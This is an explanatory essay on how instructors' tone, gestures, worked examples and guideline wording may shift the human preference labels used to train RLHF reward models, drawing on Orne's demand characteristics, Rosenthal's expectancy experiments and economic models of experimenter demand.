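# Whether instructor cues shift the human preference labels used to train reward models

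## How preference labels are made and where an instructor can influence them

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person preferred. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores each output. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because people can often tell which of two answers is better before anyone can write down a rule for deciding.

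A rater is anyone paid to give preference labels, also called an annotator, labeller or crowdworker in published work. An instructor is whoever tells raters what to do, in person or in writing. This can be a researcher, a team lead at a contracting firm, or the author of a guideline who never meets the raters. Instructors mean to influence labels, but they may also do so unintentionally, through a tone of voice, a nod, or an adjective in a question. An instructor cue is anything in an instructor's presence, voice, gesture or wording that suggests which answer the instructor wants. Psychologists have studied such cues in the laboratory for decades. Like laboratory participants, raters read instructions and give judgements, but they do so for pay, in large numbers, and often without meeting the person who wrote the instructions.

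### One label, from prompt to training loss

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the RLHF pipeline into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, if several raters saw the same output, developers combine their judgements. Third, developers train a reward model on the result. Fourth, they use the reward model to adjust the language model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives this example of a question that models answer badly: "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" Suppose the model produces two responses (both invented here). Response A says in one line that there is no reason to eat socks and that doing so could hurt you. Response B starts with the same line and adds a paragraph on what people often do after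 meditating, such as stretching or drinking water.

The rater has a guideline to follow. In the one OpenAI used for its final evaluations of InstructGPT, a good output is helpful, truthful and harmless, with truthfulness and harmlessness usually more important than helpfulness. (OpenAI put helpfulness first for the training labels, but that makes no difference to this pair.) The output should refute false premises, and both responses do. Long, rambling answers count against an output, which favours A. But a helpful output is one that helps users solve their task, and that may favour B. In borderline cases, raters were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them, and beyond that to use their best judgement. The guideline therefore narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, so the rater's decision must depend on something else. Suppose the rater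 picks B.

The screen may record more than which response the rater chose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers commonly reduce such scales to a binary signal before training. Each comparison then becomes a dataset row containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

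To learn from the row, the reward model needs a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one output. Write *x* for the prompt and *r*(*x*, *B*) for the score of response B. Then

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

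where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 means that judges prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The absolute level of the scores is irrelevant. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability unchanged.

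Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. Each row contributes one term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores B above A by 1. If the rater chose B, the loss term is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chose A, the term is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 instead of 0.27. Labels that contradict the model's current scores have the strongest effect on them. The formula doesn't include the rater, the guideline or the instructor, and a choice tipped by a stray remark on a training call produces the same row of data as one the rater considered for ten minutes.

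Real projects increase an instructor's influence in two ways. Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses, then split each ranking into all possible pairs, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. To save money, they also mostly used one rater per comparison. Their reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, from a team of about 40 contractors. The whole dataset therefore reflected whatever that small group had in common, including its instructors.

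Some developers train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, or have another AI system supply some of the labels. Coyne argues that nearly the same analysis applies to any method that trains on human preference data, with or without a reward model.

### Where the instructor reaches the rater

Stiennon and colleagues report that raters in an earlier summarisation project judged something other than the quality the researchers intended, so the resulting model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers found disappointing. To avoid this in their own project, Stiennon and colleagues kept what they called a hands-on relationship with the raters. The contacts they describe, those in the InstructGPT paper, and the common training call or video make a fairly complete list of the ways instructors communicate with raters.

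| Point of contact | What the rater gets from the instructor | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | A description of the job; a test that rewards agreement with the researchers | Text, unless there is an interview |
| Training call or video | A spoken account of the task and of good and bad answers | Voice; face and gesture if a camera is on |
| Written guideline | Criteria, priorities, rules for conflicts | Text |
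| Worked examples | Pairs with the instructor's own choice, often with reasons | Text |
| Question on the screen | The wording beside the buttons, the scale, any extra boxes to tick | Text |
| Feedback on past work | Agreement rates, disputed items, the instructor's view of them | Text, or voice in a call |
| Chat with a team lead | Answers about hard cases | Text in a chat room; voice and face in a video call |

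Stiennon and colleagues used almost all of these in one project. Raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, they ran a shared chat room and office hours, showed raters disputed items, held occasional one-on-one video calls about points of disagreement, and dismissed the lowest performers. Raters therefore had many chances to learn what the researchers preferred, and good reason to try.

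Raters encounter an instructor's voice and gestures only in live or recorded training and in calls about disagreements. These activities fill only a few rows of the table and a small part of a rater's working time. Text, including the wording of the question, appears with every item. A researcher's enthusiasm on a call may be vivid, but raters have to remember it for it to affect later labels. Evidence about an experimenter's smile and evidence about a leading sentence apply to different parts of the job, so they need separate treatment.

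Screening differs from the other points of influence because it can shift a dataset by changing who does the labeling, even if no rater's judgment changes. Ouyang and colleagues selected raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Screening may also act as a cue, since candidates who pass have learned that they need to agree with the researchers to stay on the project.

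The word "instructor" can also refer to a chain of people. Lambert writes that when a developer buys labels from a data vendor, the two first agree on instructions, which are long documents full of corner cases and priorities. The data then arrives in weekly batches, and the two use the early weeks for calibration. The rater may therefore receive one firm's paraphrase of another firm's text, revised after the first deliveries. Even projects that want raters to think for themselves communicate with them about the task. Coyne mentions a 2022 Anthropic project that left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to its crowdworkers but ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

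Both OpenAI accounts are old for this field, and it is hard to tell how closely today's projects resemble them. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and reports that, as of 2026, no one has released an open model with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Demand characteristics and expectancy effects

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) is the classic account of how people respond to an instructor's unspoken wishes. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, was looking for a task that unhypnotised people would refuse, and he failed to find one. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to continue until he returned. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half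 hours. In a second version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They continued for hours, and afterwards told Orne they had thought it was a test of endurance or something similar. He also found that acquaintances asked why when he requested five push-ups as a favour, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them.

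These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, and Orne offered them only as illustrations, but his explanation lasted. People who volunteer for an experiment assume that it has a purpose and want their part in it to be useful, so they try to work out what the study is meant to show and what a good participant would do. Orne called the cues that together convey the experimenter's hypothesis *demand characteristics*. These include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the experimenter, the laboratory and everything said or implied during the session. The procedure itself is also a cue, because anyone who takes the same test twice with a treatment in between can work out that the experimenter expects a change.

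The procedure of a rating task can also suggest to raters what matters. InstructGPT's raters recorded their overall judgement of each output and also whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. A rater who answers those questions for every item could reasonably conclude that such faults matter a lot, regardless of how much weight the guideline gives them.

Orne also suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose without being obvious. Participants who plainly see what the experimenter hopes for may try so hard to be honest that they respond in the opposite direction. If he was right, strengthening a cue won't necessarily strengthen its effect, and could reverse it.

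Orne's phrase, *demand characteristics*, refers to the cues. A *demand effect* is the change in responses that results from participants' beliefs about what the instructor wants, when the instructor did not intend that change. The requirement that the change be unintended is hard to apply to raters, because much of their job is finding out what the instructor wants. Orne attributed his participants' diligence to a regard for science. People who label chatbot answers by the hour may lack that motive, although pay and the fear of dismissal could have the same effect.

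An *expectancy effect* starts with the instructor rather than the participant. It is a change in participants' responses caused by what the instructor expects to find and unintentionally conveys. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to small movements of the people questioning him. Robert Rosenthal built a research programme on the effect in humans in the 1960s. *Low Hopes, High Expectations* (Klein, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) treats the two phenomena as closely related, because the experimenter's behaviour is one of the main things from which participants infer the hypothesis. But posture, facial expression or unconscious mimicry can also convey an expectation without the participant guessing the hypothesis. This second route requires the participant to see or hear someone, so a written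 guideline rules it out. The first route remains, since participants at a computer can still conform to the expectations they read into the instructions on the screen, as Klein and colleagues observe.

They also distinguish an experimenter's clothes or manner, which may affect everyone in a study alike and add noise, from expectations and demand, which can alter the difference between conditions and produce false findings. A similar distinction applies to pairwise comparison. If an instructor's good humour makes raters think better of every response, it adds the same constant to both scores, and the choice probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula don't change. To shift labels, a cue has to favour one kind of response over another, such as the longer one, the more cautious one, or the one that sounds like the instructor.

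### Measuring a shift, and the question to answer

Experiments in this area record responses ranging from ratings of photographs to sums of money given away. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out individual responses are. For example, raters given one set of instructions might average 4.8 on a seven-point scale, while raters given another set average 4.5. If individual ratings have an SD of 1.5, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2 SD units.

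As a rough model of choices between two responses, suppose raters' leanings about a pair follow a bell curve and a cue shifts the whole curve by 0.2 SD. If raters were evenly split beforehand, the share choosing the response the cue favours rises from 50% to 58%. If 90% of raters already agreed, a cue of the same size against the majority lowers that share to 86%. Close calls shift most, and preference datasets contain many of them. In the summarisation project, the researchers disagreed with one another on about 27% of the comparisons they checked, even though they had defined the task themselves.

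Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect instructor cues to shift labels somewhat. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they argue that raters often have no settled view and form one while answering, based on contextual cues, as survey respondents do. A view formed this way is called a *constructed preference*. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly treats RLHF judgements as survey measurements, which depend on how the designer asks. Neither argument shows how much a trainer's tone or a loaded phrase would affect a working rater.

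Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that their raters' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by the setting of a paid job and by who gave the instructions. They asked for more study of how different instruction sets affect the labels and the finished model. Individual raters' idiosyncrasies partly cancel out across a large team, but a cue that reaches everyone on the project does not. Do instructor cues move preference labels, and by how much? Is a shift of that size, in one direction across thousands of rows, enough to change which responses the reward model scores highest?

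## What counts as a demand effect when following instructions is the job

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, call participants' attempts to please the experimenter "misguided". An economist studying generosity, for instance, wants to know how much people give away when nobody is hoping for a particular amount. A client who buys preference labels pays raters to act on its wishes, so anyone who wants to measure how far instructor cues shift labels needs another way of deciding which shifts are errors.

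### One guideline and three influences

Suppose a client is training a chatbot to answer general-knowledge questions. The written guideline contains the rule "prefer accurate answers". Three worked examples follow, and in each one the client prefers the longer answer. On a weekly call, a team lead at the firm that employs the raters praises those who chose cautious answers.

The accuracy rule is a *specification*, the part of an instruction that is meant to change labels. For example, a user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver, which is about a mile above sea level. One answer gives 100 °C in a polished paragraph, and the other gives the correct 95 °C in a clumsy sentence. Some raters would pick the polished paragraph if they didn't have the rule. The rule leads them to check the figure and pick the clumsy sentence, as the client intended.

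The client chose the three examples for their accuracy, and the accurate answers happened to be longer because they included explanations. A rater then sees two answers that both give 95 °C, one of which adds a paragraph about air pressure. The accuracy rule favors neither, but the rater remembers the examples, concludes that the client likes detail, and picks the longer answer. This is a demand effect because the rater's belief about the client's wishes changed the label, and the client never meant to create that belief.

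Another rater might pick the same answer without thinking about the client, because short answers look unfinished after three long ones. Strictly speaking, that isn't a demand effect, although it is just as unintended and adds the same label to the dataset. A note that the client has no view on length should stop the rater who was trying to please the client, but it may do little for the one whose sense of a normal answer has changed.

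The call alone is not enough to classify the team lead's praise. If the client had asked the firm for more caution, the lead was passing on a specification late and by word of mouth. If the lead simply likes cautious answers, the lead meant to influence the labels but the client did not. It is sensible to go by the client's intention because the client will train on the labels, so in this case the praise causes a demand effect. The lead may also have been praising one rater for one item where caution was right, while everyone else on the call heard a general rule. If the client has never thought about caution, there is no intention to compare with until someone shows the client a few of the affected pairs and asks.

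Classifying an influence therefore requires two facts that the dataset doesn't contain. An experiment that removes the cue can establish whether the cue changes the labels, but only the client can say whether it wanted that effect. It is better to ask before the client has seen the results and grown used to them.

### The model of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give a formal model of demand effects in economic experiments. A participant chooses an action *a*, a number such as an amount of money given away or of work done. The Greek letter ζ (zeta) stands for everything about the situation, including who the participant is, whether the study takes place online or in person, and how the researcher words the information. The participant's utility is

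$$U(a,\zeta) = v(a,\zeta) + a\,\phi(\zeta)\,E[h \mid \zeta]$$

- *v*(*a*, ζ) is the participant's own payoff from the action, which combines the money at stake with the participant's tastes.
- *h* is the researcher's objective. It equals 1 if the researcher benefits from high actions and −1 if she benefits from low ones.
- *E*[*h* | ζ] is the participant's belief about that objective, given the cues in the situation. It runs from −1 (certain that she wants low actions) through 0 (no idea) to 1 (certain that she wants high ones).
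- φ(ζ) is the weight the participant puts on pleasing the researcher. The reason could be altruism, a wish to conform or a hope of reward, and the model works the same way for all of them.

The *natural action* is the one that maximises *v* alone. Participants actually choose the action that maximises the whole expression, and the demand effect is the gap between the two actions. It disappears if participants don't care about pleasing the researcher, or if they think high and low actions are equally likely to please her.

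de Quidt and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who divides $10 with a stranger and would naturally give $4. When the stranger knows about the choice, the participant guesses that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, he guesses that she wants selfishness and gives nothing. The researcher then reports a $5 effect of the stranger's knowledge, although the true effect is zero.

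The size of a demand effect also depends on how much participants mind moving away from their natural action. At the chosen action, the slope of *v* plus φ*E*[*h* | ζ] equals zero, so a small change in the belief moves the action by −φ/*v*₁₁ per unit of belief. Here *v*₁₁, the second derivative of *v* with respect to *a*, is negative and measures how sharply the payoff falls on either side of its peak. The flatter the payoff, the more a given change in belief moves the action.

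In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) note that *a* can also be the probability of a binary choice, which fits a rater choosing between two answers. Let *a* be the probability of picking the longer answer, and take the payoff *v* = −(*k*/2)(*a* − *a*₀)², where *a*₀ is the probability without any cue and *k* is how much the rater minds departing from it. The solution is *a* = *a*₀ + φ*E*[*h*]/*k*. Suppose *a*₀ is 0.5, φ is 0.2, *k* is 1, and the rater thinks it 75% likely that the client prefers length, so *E*[*h*] is 0.5. The rater then picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If the rater has a firmer view of the pair, so that *k* is 4, the figure is 52.5%.

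Beliefs come from cues. Each cue has a direction and a strength *p*, the probability that the participant assigns to its being correct and not pure noise. Two independent cues in the same direction produce a belief of

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2}{1 + p_1 p_2}$$

If the worked examples and a remark on a call each have strength 0.5 and both suggest longer responses, the combined belief is 0.8. If the remark suggests shorter responses instead, the combined belief is zero. The formula assumes that the sources are independent, so raters who use it will be overconfident if the team lead formed an impression of the client from the same three examples.

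The same arithmetic supports the paper's experimental method, which uses *demand treatments*. The researcher tells some participants that she expects a high action and others that she expects a low one. If participants on the whole want to comply, and find her statement at least as informative as the cues already in the study, the natural action lies between the two group averages. Applied to raters, however, the method would estimate what someone indifferent to the client's wishes would choose, which is not what clients pay raters for.

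In a footnote, de Quidt and colleagues allow for experimenters who fill the role of a real authority, such as an employer. A researcher interested in the total effect of an incentive may then count perceived demand as part of the situation under study. In labelling work the instructor really is an authority, so the benchmark has to include the specification. Write *E*_spec for the belief a rater would form from the specification alone, and *E*_all for the belief the rater forms from every cue. The model then needs only a small change:

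$$\text{demand effect} \approx -\frac{\phi}{v_{11}}\,\big(E_{\text{all}} - E_{\text{spec}}\big)$$

The client has no view on length, so *E*_spec is zero and the whole shift towards longer answers is a demand effect. For caution, *E*_spec is unknown until the client says whether it wanted caution. If it did all along, *E*_spec is close to 1, and the lead's praise moves labels towards the right value.

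### Wrong guesses and real changes of mind

A cue can change how people behave even when they have no wish to please. Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defines demand effects as changes in behaviour due to cues about what counts as appropriate, and argues that they can be social or purely cognitive. This wider definition includes a rater who has come to see short answers as unfinished because of such cues.

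In *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, Fleming and Zizzo (2014) gave 64 people £3 in café vouchers and told them, "you need to decide how many vouchers to destroy by shredding them". Participants could shred blank slips instead and keep every voucher, but about a third shredded at least one voucher. In a separate task, participants decided how much of £3 in cash to return to the experimenters, and those who returned more also tended to shred more vouchers. Kindness to the experimenters could explain the returned cash, but the experimenters gained nothing from the shredding. The sample was small, and participants destroyed only about 11% of the vouchers' value on average. Still, some people gave up vouchers for no purpose because the set-up implied that they should.

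Fleming and Zizzo also distinguish vertical pressure, which comes from the experimenter, from horizontal pressure, which comes from peers. They told half the participants how much people in a pilot had destroyed. Average destruction barely changed, but among those who were told, people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring concern with social approval destroyed more. Raters who discuss hard cases in a shared chat room may face both kinds.

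According to Zizzo, demand effects usually threaten an experiment only when they push behaviour in the direction the hypothesis predicts. He recommends making the hypothesis hard to guess without lying about it. Both points reverse when a client wants raters to apply its own standard. A cue then does harm when it misrepresents the client's wishes rather than when it matches them, and hiding those wishes makes raters worse at the job.

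Much therefore depends on whether raters have guessed correctly. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, separate three steps between a cue and a response. First, the participant may be aware of the hypothesis, mistaken about it, or have no idea of it. Second, a participant who has an idea of it may be motivated to comply with it or to react against it. Third, that participant uses a strategy, which can be faking, imagining, or what they call *phenomenological control*, which means producing a real experience that fits an expectation without noticing that one is doing so.

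A rater who wrongly infers that the instructors prefer longer answers, and labels accordingly, is compliant but mistaken. Corneille and Lush point out that such well-meaning participants can accidentally work against the hypothesis, and that participants who try to undermine it can end up supporting it if they misread it. A conscientious rater who studies the worked examples closely may be more likely to make this mistake than one who skims them, because close study can reveal a pattern in the examples' length.

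A rater who fakes picks the longer answer while thinking the shorter one is better. A rater who imagines tries to read the pair as the client would, and briefly finds the longer answer appealing. To a rater under phenomenological control, the longer answer simply seems better. All three give the same label, but only the first two could explain why afterwards. Corneille and Lush describe a study in which people had to say whether distilled water contained salt; about 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. In another study, researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, and none later admitted knowing it. Interviews with raters could therefore miss much of a cue's effect. The salt study concerns taste, though, and extending it to judgements of text is a guess.

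### Stakes, distance, repetition and pay

Corneille and Lush exclude ordinary payment because people who expect money work harder in ways unrelated to the hypothesis. Payment is harder to exclude in labelling projects, which also differ from laboratory sessions in stakes, distance and length. The models give no single prediction about the effects of these differences.

Higher stakes weaken the effect of cues if they make raters care more about their own best judgement. With a bonus for catching factual errors, raters lose more by departing from the accurate answer, so their other beliefs about the client affect the choice less. A higher hourly rate doesn't have this effect, since raters earn it whichever answer they choose. It may even strengthen the effect of cues, because well-paid raters have more reason to return the favour and more to lose by displeasing the client, both of which raise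 φ. In their experiments, de Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that sensitivity to demand treatments differed between real and hypothetical payments.

Raters who have less contact with the client don't see a nod or hear a tone of voice, and they probably feel less of the wish to please a person they have met. They also get fewer corrections. If the examples create a belief of 0.5 that the client likes length, one opposing remark of equal strength on a call can bring it back to zero, but a rater who never talks to anyone keeps the mistaken belief. Fleming and Zizzo suggest that people are particularly sensitive to cues while they are trying to make sense of an unfamiliar setting, and a new rater alone with a long guideline is in that position.

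Practice should weaken cues by making the setting familiar, but it also lets raters accumulate evidence about the client. Suppose a rater gets one hint each week that the client likes length, with a strength of only 0.2. By the formula for combining cues, the rater's belief rises from 0.2 after one hint to 0.77 after five and 0.97 after ten. The hints must be new and independent. Rereading the same three examples adds no evidence, though a rater may feel more certain each time. Accurate feedback, by contrast, gradually weakens the mistaken belief.

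Pay for agreement alters the model itself, since the rater's guess about the client then enters the rater's own payoff. A client can check raters with *gold questions*, test items whose answers the client fixed in advance. Let *g* be the share of items that are gold questions, *w* the value to the rater of matching the client's answer, and *q* the probability, in the rater's view, that the client's answer is the longer one. A rater who can't recognise the gold questions, and picks the longer answer with probability *a*, expects to gain from each item

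$$g\,w\,\big[a q + (1-a)(1-q)\big]$$

The slope of this expression with respect to *a* is *gw*(2*q* − 1), and 2*q* − 1 is the belief *E*[*h*], so the bonus has the same effect as adding *gw* to φ. A rater with no wish to please the client behaves like one who is eager to, and a rater who would rather defy the client complies once the bonus outweighs the resentment. Agreement pay also violates the assumption behind demand treatments that telling people what the researcher expects leaves their natural action unchanged.

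Whether labels get better or worse depends on who wrote the gold questions. If the gold answers follow the accuracy rule and vary in length, raters who favour long answers lose money and can learn to stop doing so. If the same person wrote the gold answers and chose the three examples, and an unnoticed preference for long answers shaped both, the client pays raters to reproduce that preference.

### Three views of what a label measures

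So far we have assumed that the client's standard is correct. Under other views of what a preference label records, different influences would count as demand effects.

Standard RLHF practice, as Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, assumes that every rater already prefers one response, that the task captures this preference, and that combining labels recovers the true signal. If so, a cue distorts the labels, and an ideal procedure would remove it. Any difference between a label and what the rater would have preferred without the cue counts as an error, even if the client wanted that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept these assumptions when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't skew them, which they think is true of many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer.

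Ghafouri and colleagues, whose doubts about settled preferences are strongest for judgements of value, sort responses into four types:

- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's real attitude and tends to survive a second asking or a change of wording. It is suitable for training.
- A *constructed preference*, formed while answering, carries a weak signal and calls for better questions and cautious interpretation.
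- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view but has to click something. It carries no signal, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the measuring process, such as a rater who didn't read carefully. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.

If preferences are constructed, removing a cue doesn't reveal an untouched preference, because the rater will build an answer from whatever remains. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that such answers can still be informative. A rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. A label is an error when it follows a feature the reward model shouldn't learn, such as surface wording or the order of the responses. The accidental length of three examples is another such feature.

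Their diagnostics mostly test whether a rater answers equivalent questions in the same way, and several of them could miss the effect of a cue in a guideline. Every rater has read the same examples and remembers them from week to week, so their preference for longer answers would look stable when the client repeats an item. A statistical model with a separate bias term for each rater wouldn't isolate this preference either, because all the raters share it. Only a comparison with raters who saw different examples would reveal it. Consistency checks also miss a rater who consistently reads "accurate" as "detailed"; Ghafouri and colleagues make the general point about differing interpretations.

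On the remaining view, raters apply the client's standard. Coyne calls this the *extension* model, because raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Designers who disagree with a label have no reason to keep it. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the language model to their own preferences. A label is wrong only if it differs from what the client would have chosen, so a cue that helps raters match the client's choice is welcome even if nobody intended it.

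Coyne contrasts extension with two other roles, both of which require raters to be independent of the client. In the *evidence* model, raters tell designers a fact or a community's view that the designers don't already know. In the *authority* model, a representative group of raters makes decisions that designers have reason to act on even when the designers disagree. Calibrating raters through worked examples suppresses the independence their authority depends on. The client's three examples would therefore be a mistake under the authority model even if they had included short answers.

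Applied to the invented project, the three views give these verdicts:

| What the label records | Rater picks 95 °C because of the accuracy rule | Rater picks the longer answer because of the examples | Rater picks the cautious answer because of the lead's praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference the rater already holds | Error if the rater liked the polished answer better, unless the client asked only about accuracy | Error | Error, even if the client wanted caution |
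| A preference the rater forms while answering | No error; the rule supplies a relevant consideration | Error; the choice follows an accident of the examples | No error if caution is a good reason in this case and the praise only brought it to mind |
| The client's standard | No error | Error, unless the client turns out to prefer length | Depends on what the client wanted |

Projects don't always tell raters which role they have. Coyne objects that InstructGPT's call for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs leaves open whether raters should follow company policy, community standards or their own understanding of those words. If raters choose differently, the same cue can introduce error into some labels and improve others.

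Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and choosing the raters' role in each. In the invented project, raters could judge accuracy independently, so that the client finds out when its own answer key is wrong. The client could set a rule for length in the guideline. An influence on length judgments would then be an error only if it led raters away from that rule. Any influence that made raters less willing to report a factual mistake would be an error, regardless of what the client hoped to hear.

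## Face-to-face experiments on presence, tone and gesture

Bischoff and Frank (2011), in *Good news for experimenters*, ran the most direct test of an instructor's manner. They had a professional actor play the instructor in an economic experiment and deliberately try to bias participants through nonverbal cues. They found only weak evidence of an effect, and only among women.

The result is reassuring about ordinary instructors, who have less skill than an actor and usually don't want to bias anyone. But a deliberate cue may differ from an unintentional one. Participants may notice the effort, and Orne suspected that such obvious cues lose their effect or backfire. Economic experiments also normally pay people according to their choices, so following a hint can cost them money. A rater torn between two chatbot answers often loses nothing by following a hint, so in the model of de Quidt and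 colleagues, the same belief about what the experimenter wants shifts the rater's choice more.

Any laboratory test of this kind needs many participants to detect a small shift. Comparing two groups of 100 people each gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 SD, but the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 SD requires about 390 people per group. If only one actor plays the instructor, adding participants won't show whether the results hold for other instructors.

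The finding about women needs care because testing men and women separately can suggest a difference where none exists. If a cue affects nobody and each test uses the usual 5% level, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the cue affects both sexes equally and each test has an even chance of detecting it, exactly one test will detect it half the time. To show that women are more susceptible, researchers have to test the difference between the sexes directly. Earlier evidence gives little support for such a difference. Rosenthal's *The Experimenter's Hypothesis as Unintended Determinant of Experimental Results* (1963) reports that most of his group's experiments compared the sexes and typically found no difference, though one found women easier to bias.

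### Rosenthal's photo-rating experiments

Rosenthal's experiments found more, and they resemble labelling more closely than an economic game does. He and Kermit Fode cut photographs of faces from a weekly news magazine and kept those that most people see as neither successful nor unsuccessful. Subjects rated whether each person had been experiencing success or failure, from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). The experimenters were students. Rosenthal and Fode told half of them that their subjects should average about +5, and the other half about −5.

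All the experimenters read the same instructions aloud. In a typical version, they could add only hello and goodbye, and had to write down any departure from the script. They held up each photograph for no more than five seconds and wrote down the rating the subject called out. The script didn't mention the expected average.

Across three such experiments, 30 experimenters tested about 375 subjects. In each one, every experimenter in the +5 group obtained a higher average than every experimenter in the −5 group. With five experimenters in each group, chance alone would produce that split, in the predicted direction, once in 252 tries.

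The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, gives mean ratings of 4.05 for the +5 group and −0.95 for the −5 group, a gap of five points on a 21-point scale. Rosenthal's 1966 book *Experimenter Effects in Behavioral Research* gives about 0.4 and −0.1 for what appears to be the same experiment, in which subjects rated ten photographs. The two accounts would agree if Chow's figures were totals over ten photographs, in which case the average ratings differed by only about half a point. Even with a gap that small, every experimenter in the +5 group can have a higher average than every experimenter in the −5 group, because each experimenter's average covers a dozen or more subjects and so varies much less than one person's answers.

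By 1963 Rosenthal's group had run twenty studies, twelve of which allowed an analysis of this bias. Rosenthal reported that it appeared in all twelve, with a median significance level of 0.02 and a weakest level of 0.08. He also mentioned a master's thesis by Ursula Ekren, in which eight experimenters gave 32 subjects an intelligence test and the experimenters' expectations had no effect on the scores. He doubted that they had taken in the expectations she tried to give them. Another explanation is that expectations have less influence on a test with right answers than on judgments of a neutral face.

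### How an expectation gets through a fixed script

Rosenthal and his colleagues found that the bias was already present in ratings of the first photograph, before there was any answer to reward. Experimenters must therefore have conveyed something while they greeted the subjects, seated them and read the instructions. If the bias had come from experimenters rewarding the ratings they hoped for, perhaps with a nod or a warmer look after each one, it should have grown from photograph to photograph, but if anything it shrank.

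Fode tried to separate the effects of sight and sound by having some experimenters work behind a screen and others stay silent throughout. According to Rosenthal's summary, tone of voice was probably enough to transmit the bias, but visual cues could add greatly to it. Rosenthal's group also asked subjects to describe their experimenters. Subjects tended to rate the more biasing experimenters as more likeable, more interested, slower to speak and more likely to gesture. These correlations don't show that a friendly manner causes bias, but they also don't suggest that subjects saw anything improper in these experimenters.

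Duncan and Rosenthal (1968), in *Vocal Emphasis in Experimenters' Instruction Reading as Unintended Determinant of Subjects' Responses*, examined whether experimenters cue subjects through how they read the instructions. The photo-rating script describes both ends of the scale, so a reader can stress the words for success a little more than the words for failure. Duncan and Rosenthal found that subjects' ratings tended towards the end of the scale that the experimenter had stressed. Again the evidence is correlational, since an experimenter who stresses one end may also smile. But it does show that two people can deliver the same text differently, so a client who approves a script for a training call has not approved the emphasis the reader will give it.

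Some of Rosenthal's other experiments have close parallels in labelling projects:

- **Passing an expectation down a chain.** Fourteen experimenters first tested 76 subjects, with the usual expectations of +5 or −5. Each then trained and supervised two assistants, who tested subjects of their own. Nobody gave the assistants an expected average, but their bias tracked that of their supervisor, with a correlation of 0.67. A team lead at a data vendor might likewise pick up a client's leaning without hearing the client state it.
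- **Early results.** Twelve experimenters tested six subjects each. For some of them, the first two subjects were accomplices who gave the expected ratings. For others, the accomplices gave unexpected ones. The last four subjects were genuine, and their ratings shifted in the same direction as the accomplices' had. If the first week's labels happen to favour long answers, a team lead may come to expect long answers and convey that on the next call.
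- **The instructor's own taste.** In eight experiments, with 145 experimenters and more than 800 subjects, the experimenters rated the photographs themselves before testing anyone. The correlation between their ratings and their subjects' ranged from −0.49 to +0.65. An instructor's private opinion therefore had no dependable effect, even in the laboratory where planted expectations did.

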